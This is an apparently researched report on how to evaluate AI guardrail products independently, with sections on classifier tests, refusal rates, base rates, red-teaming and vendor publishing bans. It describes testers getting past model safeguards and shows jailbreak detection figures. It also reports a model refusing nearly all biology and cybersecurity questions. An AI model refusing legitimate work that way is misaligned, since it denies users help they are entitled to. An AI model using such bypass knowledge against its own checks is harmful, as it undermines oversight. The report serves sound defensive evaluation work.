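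Governments have tested the classifiers too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found weaknesses before and after the classifiers went into use. The company gave them unguarded models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores, far more access than a customer would get. But the arrangement was voluntary, and much of what the public knows about the results comes from Anthropic. For example, Anthropic itself reported in June 2026 that CAISI's researchers found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

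AISI's report supports part of this account, since it lists Constitutional Classifiers among the measures behind recent progress in the best-defended systems. But AISI also says that its testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tried, with methods that worked across a range of malicious requests. Evidently, a well-funded guardrail can make harmful answers much harder to get, but not impossible.

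The results are also little evidence about the products that most deployers can buy. Waibl and colleagues left Constitutional Classifiers out of BELLS-O because Anthropic doesn't sell them as a separate product. An outside vendor might not be able to copy the 2026 design, because the first stage reads the internal activity of the model it protects. The developer of a closed model can see that activity, but a guardrail vendor normally can't. Anthropic's tests therefore show that guardrails can greatly reduce harmful answers, but not that the guardrail a retailer buys will do so.

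A low refusal rate is also not guaranteed to last. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93 percent when the weaker model answered the refused questions and 56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Few people who used Fable 5 to write emails would have noticed the refusals, but it was of little use to a biologist. As with the web filters that blocked sexual health pages, the average refusal rate may not show which users are most affected.

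### Whether weak protection makes people careless

Some critics argue that weak protection is worse than none because it reassures people. This is true only if people overestimate the protection, take fewer precautions as a result, and lose more safety by doing so than the product adds. Most of the evidence on parents concerns whether they overestimate the protection.

Some parents probably overestimate how well their controls work. Turner's *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds* describes a survey by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, of more than 4,000 British children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. It found that 91 percent of the parents said they used parental controls or monitoring tools, and 41 percent of the children said they had tried to get round them. About half of those who tried found it easy. In a Czech survey of 2,946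 parents and their children, parents who used technical controls or monitoring felt better informed about their child's risky activities online, but parents in general often underestimated the more harmful experiences, such as being a target of online hate.

There is much less evidence that parents relax. A survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that 92 percent of parents had rules to keep their children safe online and 68 percent monitored what their children did. More than half felt they struggled to keep their children safe, so they don't seem complacent. But a national average can't show whether parents do less after installing a filter. The British regulator's interviews with 30 children and their parents gave mixed evidence. Many parents relied for reassurance on being able to see what their child was doing, but many also felt resigned.

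Controls might also weaken other protection by keeping children ignorant. In a small interview study described by Stuff (2025), six children did not know that their parents were using controls, and at least two did not know why a parent would. A child who has never heard why a site is blocked may be less prepared for similar material on a friend's phone. This is plausible, but interviews with a few children can't show how often it happens.

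The strongest reply to the critics comes from research on other safety measures. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, looked for risk compensation, the tendency to behave less safely after adopting a protective measure. Systematic reviews had found little or no sign of it among people who wore cycle helmets or were vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. In six randomised trials, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents, people given face masks washed their hands no less than others. However, a later review of 47 papers on face coverings found no consistent evidence either way.

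These findings make it unwise to assume that a filter makes parents careless, but filters differ from masks in two ways. First, monitoring software is meant to do some of a parent's watching, whereas a mask does not replace hand-washing. Second, a filter's benefit may be small. Mantzari and colleagues argue that any carelessness is unlikely to cancel the benefit of a protective measure, which is reassuring when that benefit is large. But if a filter hardly reduces a 15-year-old's exposure, a small drop in the parents' attention could outweigh the benefit.

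Anthropic has described a clear case of a guardrail changing a company's decision. It says that without the very broad biology classifier, it would have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months. The guardrail therefore allowed Anthropic to put a more dangerous model into wide use sooner. Anthropic made this trade deliberately and accepted many wrongly blocked questions to reduce the risk. But if the classifier had been weaker than the company believed, it could have been worse than no guardrail, because the public would have faced a danger that a delay would have postponed.

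One company's account of one release doesn't show how deployers usually behave. There appears to be no published study of whether companies spend less on human review or give their chatbots riskier tasks after buying a guardrail.

### The case for a cheap, imperfect layer

The precautionary reply is that a cheap safeguard is worth having when the possible harm is serious, even if nobody has proved its benefit. People install smoke alarms without waiting for a local trial. A guardrail also doesn't have to stop everything, because it is usually one of several layers. Anthropic, for example, describes its classifiers as one part of a system that includes access controls and training the model to refuse.

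Sharma and colleagues measured what the layers added, using a sample of the prompts that outsiders had written to break the prototype. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16 percent of them. Safety training reduced this to 14 percent, a classifier that checked prompts reduced it to 2 percent, and a second classifier that checked answers reduced it to 0.5 percent. These classifiers came from the prototype, which refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic. An improved version gave even fewer harmful answers while refusing about 1.7 percent of ordinary traffic, although the testers had not been trying to break that version.

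Extra layers help most when they make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent, but if they miss the same requests, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a classifier with a system that reads the model's internal activity worked better than combining two ordinary classifiers, whose mistakes were more alike. A deployer who buys two similar guardrails may therefore get much less protection than two guardrails with unrelated mistakes would provide.

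An imperfect layer can also delay misuse. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, AISI needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the first and more than seven hours for the second. The institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. This is a good argument for guardrails on the most advanced models, but a weaker one for a guardrail on a shop's chatbot, because the chatbot may run on a model that many other companies also offer.

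How much evidence a guardrail needs depends on what it is for. A retailer can reasonably switch one on if it costs little and rarely blocks harmless questions, even though nobody has measured its protective effect, just as a parent can reasonably install a free filter for a six-year-old. A company that wants to dismiss its human reviewers, or to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, should need much stronger evidence because it would be giving up another protection.

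## How to evaluate a guardrail product independently

To evaluate a guardrail thoroughly, testers need to start by writing down what counts as harm. They then need to count false alarms on the buyer's ordinary traffic, find out what the guardrail blocks that the model would not have refused, and finally compare people who use a chatbot with the guardrail to people who use it without. Most published tests do little of this. Some vendors decline to take part in tests, and at least one large security company forbids its customers to publish test results.

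### Define the harm first

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a guardrail for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A worried parent might ask for the largest safe dose of paracetamol, but so could someone considering suicide, and the chain has to decide how to handle the question. If it leaves this decision to the vendor, or to whoever labelled a public dataset, its evaluation will measure how well the product follows somebody else's rules.

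Public benchmarks and guardrail policies differ a lot in what they count as harmful. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the AI company Reflection built to review logged conversations, with a policy covering 14 kinds of harm. Before testing it on ten public benchmarks, the researchers had two AI models check every item against that policy. They removed the items whose original label conflicted with the policy according to both models, which were 16.0 percent of the requests and 16.2 percent of the responses. If the two models were right, a guardrail that followed Reflection's policy perfectly would have been marked wrong on about one in six of the original items.

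This filtering makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether a guardrail follows its own policy, and the researchers report the unfiltered results too. But a buyer with a different policy can't rely on the filtered scores. The two models used as judges were also compared with Reflection's guardrail, and removing items on which both disagreed with the label probably raised their scores.

It is safer to have people label the test items, or at least check the labels. When Reflection used a panel of AI models to label training examples, the panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. With labels that uncertain, one product's lead of two or three points may mean very little. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used a better procedure, in which two researchers independently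 labelled each post from the social network Bluesky and a third settled their disagreements.

The definition needs to be detailed. Majumdar and colleagues found that AI models flagged roughly half as many posts when they received detailed rules and exceptions instead of only a short description of each forbidden category. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what a safeguard must prevent, whom it must stop and what they assume. The institute wrote this for companies that develop the most advanced models, but a pharmacy can do the same. It might write that its chatbot must not tell a distressed customer how much of a medicine would be fatal, then record a decision on each of 50 borderline questions.

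The chain should also set its pass marks before anyone runs the test, just as Przybylski and Nash filed their predictions in advance.

### Use items the vendor has not seen

Public test items become less useful as developers train on them. Ovalle and colleagues found that many models scored above 95 percent on several public benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell a good guardrail from a very good one.

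Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, give some idea of how much a familiar dataset can flatter a product. The two researchers, from the University of Edinburgh, assembled 500 prompts of their own and also ran each tool on a public collection of 662. These are the results for five of the tools:

| Tool | Attacks detected, new prompts | Attacks detected, public dataset | Harmless prompts flagged, new | Harmless prompts flagged, public |
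|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 70.7% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 44.4% | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 38.9% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 41.4% | 12.3% | 1.0% |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 45.2% | 9.0% | 1.2% |

Palit and Woods report that all the tools did better on the public dataset, and suggest that its attacks were simpler or that vendors had trained on it. The table supports this for the three proprietary products at the top, which detected more attacks and flagged fewer harmless prompts. The two open-source tools at the bottom detected fewer attacks. Their overall accuracy rose mainly because 60 percent of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 24 percent of the new ones, and a tool that flags few prompts scores well when most of them are harmless.

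The source of the attacks also matters. Among the new prompts, about 35 percent of the attacks generated by one automated program got past the tools on average, compared with 73 percent of those from another. A tester could therefore change a product's score greatly by changing the mix of sources, and should report the results for each source separately. Ideally, some of the attacks would come from real logs. In its *Whole Product Testing Guidelines* (2018), written for antivirus tests, AMTSO recommends test items that match the threats users face. Palit and Woods acknowledge that their attacks were inspired by researchers, not real attackers.

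Testers also need to send the guardrail the same input it would receive in use, because testing with prompts alone can give a buyer misleading detection and false-positive rates. When Palit and Woods added the chatbot's own instructions to each prompt, Lakera Guard's detection rate rose from 50 to 71 percent, but its false-positive rate also rose, from about 6 to 14 percent.

### Count false alarms on ordinary traffic

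Three-quarters of the prompts that Palit and Woods assembled were malicious, which they note is the reverse of real traffic. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful before any filtering, need not change a filter's detection rate or false-positive rate, but it greatly affects precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives a million prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The guardrail has a detection rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful prompts. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged prompts are harmful, a precision of about 9 percent, so the guardrail blocks more than ten ordinary customer questions for every harmful prompt it stops.

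The same guardrail looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of the million prompts that are harmful | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a typical balanced test) | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 2.7% | 25,650 | 9,730 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 1% |

The 2.7 percent comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 of them unsafe. With so few unsafe posts, the true share could plausibly be about 2 to 4 percent. People also ask a pharmacy different things than they post on a social network, so each buyer has to estimate its own base rate.

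The Bluesky results show that precision can mislead when a vendor quotes it without the base rate. On the random posts, the precision of four general AI models ranged from 31 to 55 percent. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled, 84 percent of which were unsafe, the same models reached 87 or 88 percent. Yet they wrongly flagged a much larger share of the safe posts in the labelled set. A rough calculation from the published scores suggests that Google's Gemini 3.5 flagged about 1.5 percent of the safe random posts and about two-thirds of the safe labelled posts, many of which were presumably borderline. Its precision still rose because only 16 percent of the labelled posts were safe.

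A precision of 9 percent may be tolerable if a flag only sends the conversation to a human reviewer, although a reviewer who sees ten false alarms for every real one may stop checking flags carefully. Low precision is a more serious problem if the guardrail blocks the customer. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the guardrail would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent for half of its flags to be correct.

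A small test cannot establish a rate that low. A product that flags none of BELLS-O's 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-flag rate of about 1 percent, which would produce the 9,990 false flags in the example. To rule out a rate above 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless prompts and no false flags.

The best source of harmless prompts is the buyer's own log. The pharmacy could run the guardrail on 10,000 random conversations with blocking turned off, then have staff read everything it flagged. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, staff would have only about 100 conversations to read.

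Finding what the guardrail missed is much harder. In the example, the 50 missed prompts are among some 989,000 that the guardrail let through, or about 1 in 20,000. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would almost certainly find none. Reviewers will find more if they focus on conversations that scored just below the threshold or that a different filter flagged, but those conversations are not a random sample, so the raw count would not give the detection rate.

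A buyer comparing several products should first set each to the same false-positive rate. Ovalle and colleagues did this in their own benchmark. On F1, a score that combines precision with the detection rate, Reflection's guardrail and the general model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were practically tied on requests, at 88.8 and 88.5 percent. When each could flag at most 5 percent of safe requests, Reflection's guardrail caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6 percent. Reflection was testing its own product, and a 5 percent limit would still allow about 50,000 false flags in a million prompts. But the method is sound, and the researchers sensibly advise users to choose the threshold on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

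### Measure what the guardrail adds to the model

In most tests, a guardrail gets credit for flagging requests that the chatbot would have refused anyway. Take an invented chatbot that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests without any guardrail. If a guardrail catches 5 of the 10 requests that the model would have answered, it prevents 5 harmful answers, however many of the other 90 it also flags. Here are three invented guardrails for that chatbot:

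| Guardrail | Flagged, of the 90 the model refuses | Flagged, of the 10 the model answers | Detection rate | Harmful answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| C | 40 | 8 | 48% | 8 |

A buyer who chose by detection rate would pick A and get less protection than C provides. This could easily happen in practice, because the requests that models have learned to refuse are probably also the easiest for guardrails to recognise.

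*SoK*, a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), separately measures the share of attacks that the guardrail lets pass and the share that produce a harmful answer from the model and guardrail together. To find out what the guardrail adds, testers run the same requests through the chatbot with the guardrail on and off, then subtract one rate of harmful answers from the other. They should repeat each request several times, because a model may refuse it once and answer it the next time.

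How much protection a guardrail adds depends on the model it is used with. In an example from LatticeFlow AI, a company that assesses AI systems, the model Qwen 3 32B rejected about 25 percent of attacks by itself and about 99 percent with a guardrail, a gain of about 74 percentage points. On a model that already rejected 95 percent of the same attacks, no guardrail could add more than 5 points. A vendor can therefore get impressive before-and-after results by testing on a weak model, so a buyer should ask for results on the model it plans to use.

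The same subtraction works for a guardrail's drawbacks. If the pharmacy's model already refuses some harmless questions about sleeping pills, the chain needs to know how many more customers the guardrail will turn away. Wang and colleagues measure the extra delay this way, by comparing response times with and without the guardrail. LatticeFlow AI reports that the guardrail in its example correctly passed about 99 percent of normal interactions. It therefore wrongly flagged about 1 percent, the same rate that produced nearly ten thousand false flags in the pharmacy's million prompts.

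### Have people try to defeat it

Human testers should also have a set amount of time to get a harmful answer out of the complete system by any method, because fixed prompts can't imitate a person who keeps rephrasing. The published report should give the number of testers, their skill level, how long they worked, how many succeeded and how quickly. The methods that worked should go privately to the vendor and the deployer, since publishing them would help attackers.

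A guardrail's block rate per attempt can be very misleading. If a guardrail stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a person learns from each refusal or repeats an approach that will never work, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A buyer learns more from the share of testers who got through within ten minutes, an hour or a day.

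The testers should resemble the people the guardrail has to stop. For the pharmacy, that may mean a distressed customer who rephrases the question four or five times, and untrained volunteers could imitate this. A bank whose chatbot can move money between accounts should hire specialists. Palit and Woods considered only attackers with ordinary chat access, citing research that found most real attacks on machine learning systems use simple methods. Their results are relevant to the pharmacy but would not reassure the bank.

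A test can include many attacks without being thorough. NSS Labs, a security testing company, says its new programme for AI protection products runs hundreds of thousands of attack variations across eight areas, such as prompt injection and data theft. If most of these are rewordings of a few hundred ideas, they provide much less information than the same number of distinct attacks would. BELLS-O's jailbreak data has this problem, with 836 versions of one harmless sentence.

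AISI recommends having outsiders either do this sort of testing or assess the developer's evidence. Outsiders have less reason than the developer to stop looking for flaws once the product appears to pass.

### Compare people with and without the guardrail

To measure whether the guardrail protects people, and not just how it handles requests, researchers need to compare customers who have it with customers who don't. The pharmacy chain could randomly assign half its customer accounts to get the guardrail for the first three months. It should randomise accounts instead of single conversations, because a customer whose question is blocked may start a new conversation and ask again. Low take-up diluted the effect of the software offer in the Chilean experiment, but it would hardly matter here because the chain itself would switch the guardrail on for everyone in the assigned group.

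Researchers could then compare how many customers in each group received a harmful answer, how many customers with harmless requests gave up, and how many blocked customers found the same information elsewhere. They would need a follow-up survey to learn what blocked customers found elsewhere, and some people would not answer honestly. Researchers must not use the guardrail to score its own results. Human reviewers should read a sample of responses from both groups without knowing which group each came from, so someone has to hide the guardrail's standard refusal message first.

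Companies that are unwilling to leave half their customers without the guardrail for months can use a staggered rollout instead. If the chain runs separate chatbots for 12 regions, it could switch the guardrail on in two more regions each month, in random order, until all of them have it after six months. Each month, researchers compare the regions that have the guardrail with those that don't have it yet. A flu outbreak or an update to the underlying model would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result than in a simple before-and-after comparison. However, because there are only 12 regions rather than thousands of accounts, one unusual region can sway the result.

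Neither design is ethical in every case. A company should not remove a protection that is probably working from people in crisis to test its effect. A staggered rollout is easier to defend when the company could not have installed the guardrail everywhere at once, because then nobody waits longer than they otherwise would. When the stakes are higher, researchers can give everyone basic protection and randomise only the part they are unsure about, such as a stricter threshold or a refusal message that includes a helpline number. People outside the company should have the power to stop the trial early. Customers should also know that staff may read their conversations, which is a sensitive matter when the conversations are about medicines.

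Rare harms are difficult to study even when a trial is ethical. Suppose 1 in 100 customers would receive a harmful answer during the trial without the guardrail, and the guardrail would halve that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about 4,700 customers in each group. If the outcome is a serious injury that happens to 1 in 100,000 customers, they need about 4.7 million in each group. Few deployers have that many users, and most would not learn of the injuries. In most trials, researchers will therefore have to count harmful answers and assume that fewer of them means fewer injuries. The filter surveys are a reason to check that assumption whenever possible, at least by asking what blocked users did next.

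Evaluators can't run a trial for the rarest and worst harms, such as a chemical attack, so they have to argue from adversarial tests and estimates of how many people would try to cause them. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example of such an argument, known as a safety case. A safety case's conclusion is only as good as its estimates, but writing out the argument at least lets other people see which estimate they disagree with.

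### Retest when something changes

A guardrail's score can change even if the buyer changes nothing, as Lakera Guard's did in the six months between two runs of BELLS-O. Attackers also find new methods. AISI recommends that developers plan regular reassessments from the start, and Palit and Woods suggest testing proprietary tools repeatedly over time. An update to the chatbot's model should also trigger a new test, because it changes which requests the model refuses by itself and so what the guardrail adds.

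Testers need a fixed set of items to show whether the product has changed and a fresh set to show how it handles new attacks. SIP-Bench similarly replaced some of its pages for each round and kept the others. The fixed set gradually becomes less useful, though, because many guardrails run on the vendor's servers and the vendor receives every test item. Palit and Woods raise the possibility that vendors train on what users submit. If a product improves a lot on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, such training is a likely explanation.

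Two scores are comparable only if the tests were run under the same conditions. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for a tool that runs many guardrails, describes software that treats scores as comparable only if details such as the dataset version match. Testers should also record the guardrail's version, which some vendors make easy to do. According to *Lakera Guard*, a page in the same documentation, users can ask that product to report its build and model version with each answer.

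### Who pays and who chooses the items

The people who design, run and publish an independent evaluation have no stake in the product's sales and do not need the vendor's approval. Public money makes this easier. The European Commission paid for SIP-Bench, and BELLS-O had a grant from AISI, so neither group of testers depended on the companies whose products scored badly. But public funding runs out. SIP-Bench ended in 2016, and a grant for one benchmark does not pay for retesting every six months.

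Vendors are the obvious alternative source of funding. Waibl and colleagues point out that Guardrails AI's products top most categories in the company's AI Guardrails Index. Funding from several vendors is less risky than funding from one, because each wants its own product to win, but they may all prefer a test that makes guardrails in general look good. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported an NSS Labs white paper on how to test guardrails. AWS and Microsoft both sell guardrails. The paper argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests, which reflects badly on the industry but could help vendors sell guardrails and testers sell tests of them.

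The antivirus industry has dealt with vendor-funded testing for years. Its standards body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), accepts that a laboratory can do unbiased work under contract to a vendor. But its principles require testers to disclose any relationship that could influence them, eWeek reported. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) names its sponsor, AVLab itself, on the cover. Buyers should expect to find the sponsor of a guardrail comparison just as quickly.

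AMTSO's testing standard requires a laboratory to write a detailed test plan and formally notify vendors before it begins testing. At least one test of AI security products has followed this procedure. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is the plan for a test with 32 scenarios, covering prompts, answers and the documents a system retrieves. SecureIQLab says that nobody commissioned the test. AMTSO lists 23 March 2026 as the date of the notice to vendors and 4 April as the start of the test.

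Vendors who are told about a test in advance can point out that the laboratory has configured their product wrongly, which would have prevented a lot of argument over some web filter tests, but they can also tune the product for the test. A reasonable compromise is to tell vendors the method and settings but not the test items, and to buy the product through the same channel as any other customer. AMTSO's standard mainly regulates how a laboratory plans and announces a test, and SecureIQLab states in its plan that it alone is responsible for the content. Buyers therefore still have to judge whether a compliant test used realistic attacks and ordinary harmless prompts.

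In June 2026 AMTSO released a first draft of more specific guidance, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products*, which covers security products that involve AI agents. The contributors work for vendors such as Gen Digital and F-Secure and for laboratories such as AV-TEST, which also certifies parental controls. AMTSO's board also includes both vendors and testers. This mix makes companies more likely to accept the rules, but it does not guarantee that anyone represents the buyers, let alone the people the products are supposed to protect.

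AISI doesn't sell guardrails, but its role is limited in other ways. The trade association techUK (2024) reported soon after the institute's creation that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, publish only selected results and not certify systems as safe. This secrecy protects the test items, but it also means outsiders have to trust the institute's account. A company choosing a guardrail for its website has no AISI ranking to consult.

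### Who may test and publish

Independent testers first need access to the products. In the summer of 2024, Palit and Woods found 13 guardrail tools, nine proprietary and four open-source. They evaluated all four open-source tools but only three of the proprietary ones, because most of the proprietary vendors did not take part. Lakera gave them free access, which they took as a sign of openness to outside scrutiny.

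The vendors missing from such a comparison are unlikely to be a random sample. A vendor that expects to do badly has more reason to ignore the researchers' email, although a small company may simply have been too busy to reply. The products tested may therefore be better than the market as a whole, as with certificates for parental controls, where vendors choose whether to apply. Sophos' *Principles of Third-Party Testing*, published by a security vendor, recommends that test reports state which vendors participated and which declined. This adds only a line to the report and makes declining a little more embarrassing. Palit and Woods, more ambitiously, suggest working with an organisation that has enough influence to bring vendors in, such as MITRE, an American non-profit that already evaluates security products.

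A tester who has access to a product may still not be allowed to publish the results. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), which covers the security company's products in general, forbids customers to "disclose, publish or otherwise make publicly available any benchmark, performance or comparison tests". The ban also covers tests by anyone the customer hires. The agreement limits most damages to a million dollars or the price of the product, whichever is greater, but that limit doesn't apply to breaches of this section. A university or a small consultancy would have to weigh that risk carefully before publishing.

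A contract term that bans customers from publishing test results lets a vendor advertise its own accuracy figures while preventing those customers from publishing results that contradict them. American advertising law requires the vendor to have evidence for an accuracy claim, but it doesn't free customers from the term they agreed to. Vendors can defend the ban on the grounds that a careless tester may configure a product badly, publish a damaging figure and never correct it, but the ban applies equally to careful tests. Each buyer can still test the product privately, so 100 buyers may pay for the same test and learn nothing from one another.

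ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a less restrictive clause from Cloudflare. It lets customers publish benchmarks if they include everything needed to replicate them and agree that Cloudflare may test their services in return. These conditions would deter careless testers but still let careful ones publish. For a guardrail, however, "everything needed" might include the test items, and publishing those would make them useless for the next test. A better clause would require testers to publish the method, settings, product version and raw counts, and let them show the items in confidence to a third party if the vendor disputes the result.

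Sophos calls on vendors to remove "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on testing and publishing. Even if vendors don't, a government department or a large bank can make the right to publish its test results a condition of signing a contract. Smaller companies without that bargaining power could then use the results.
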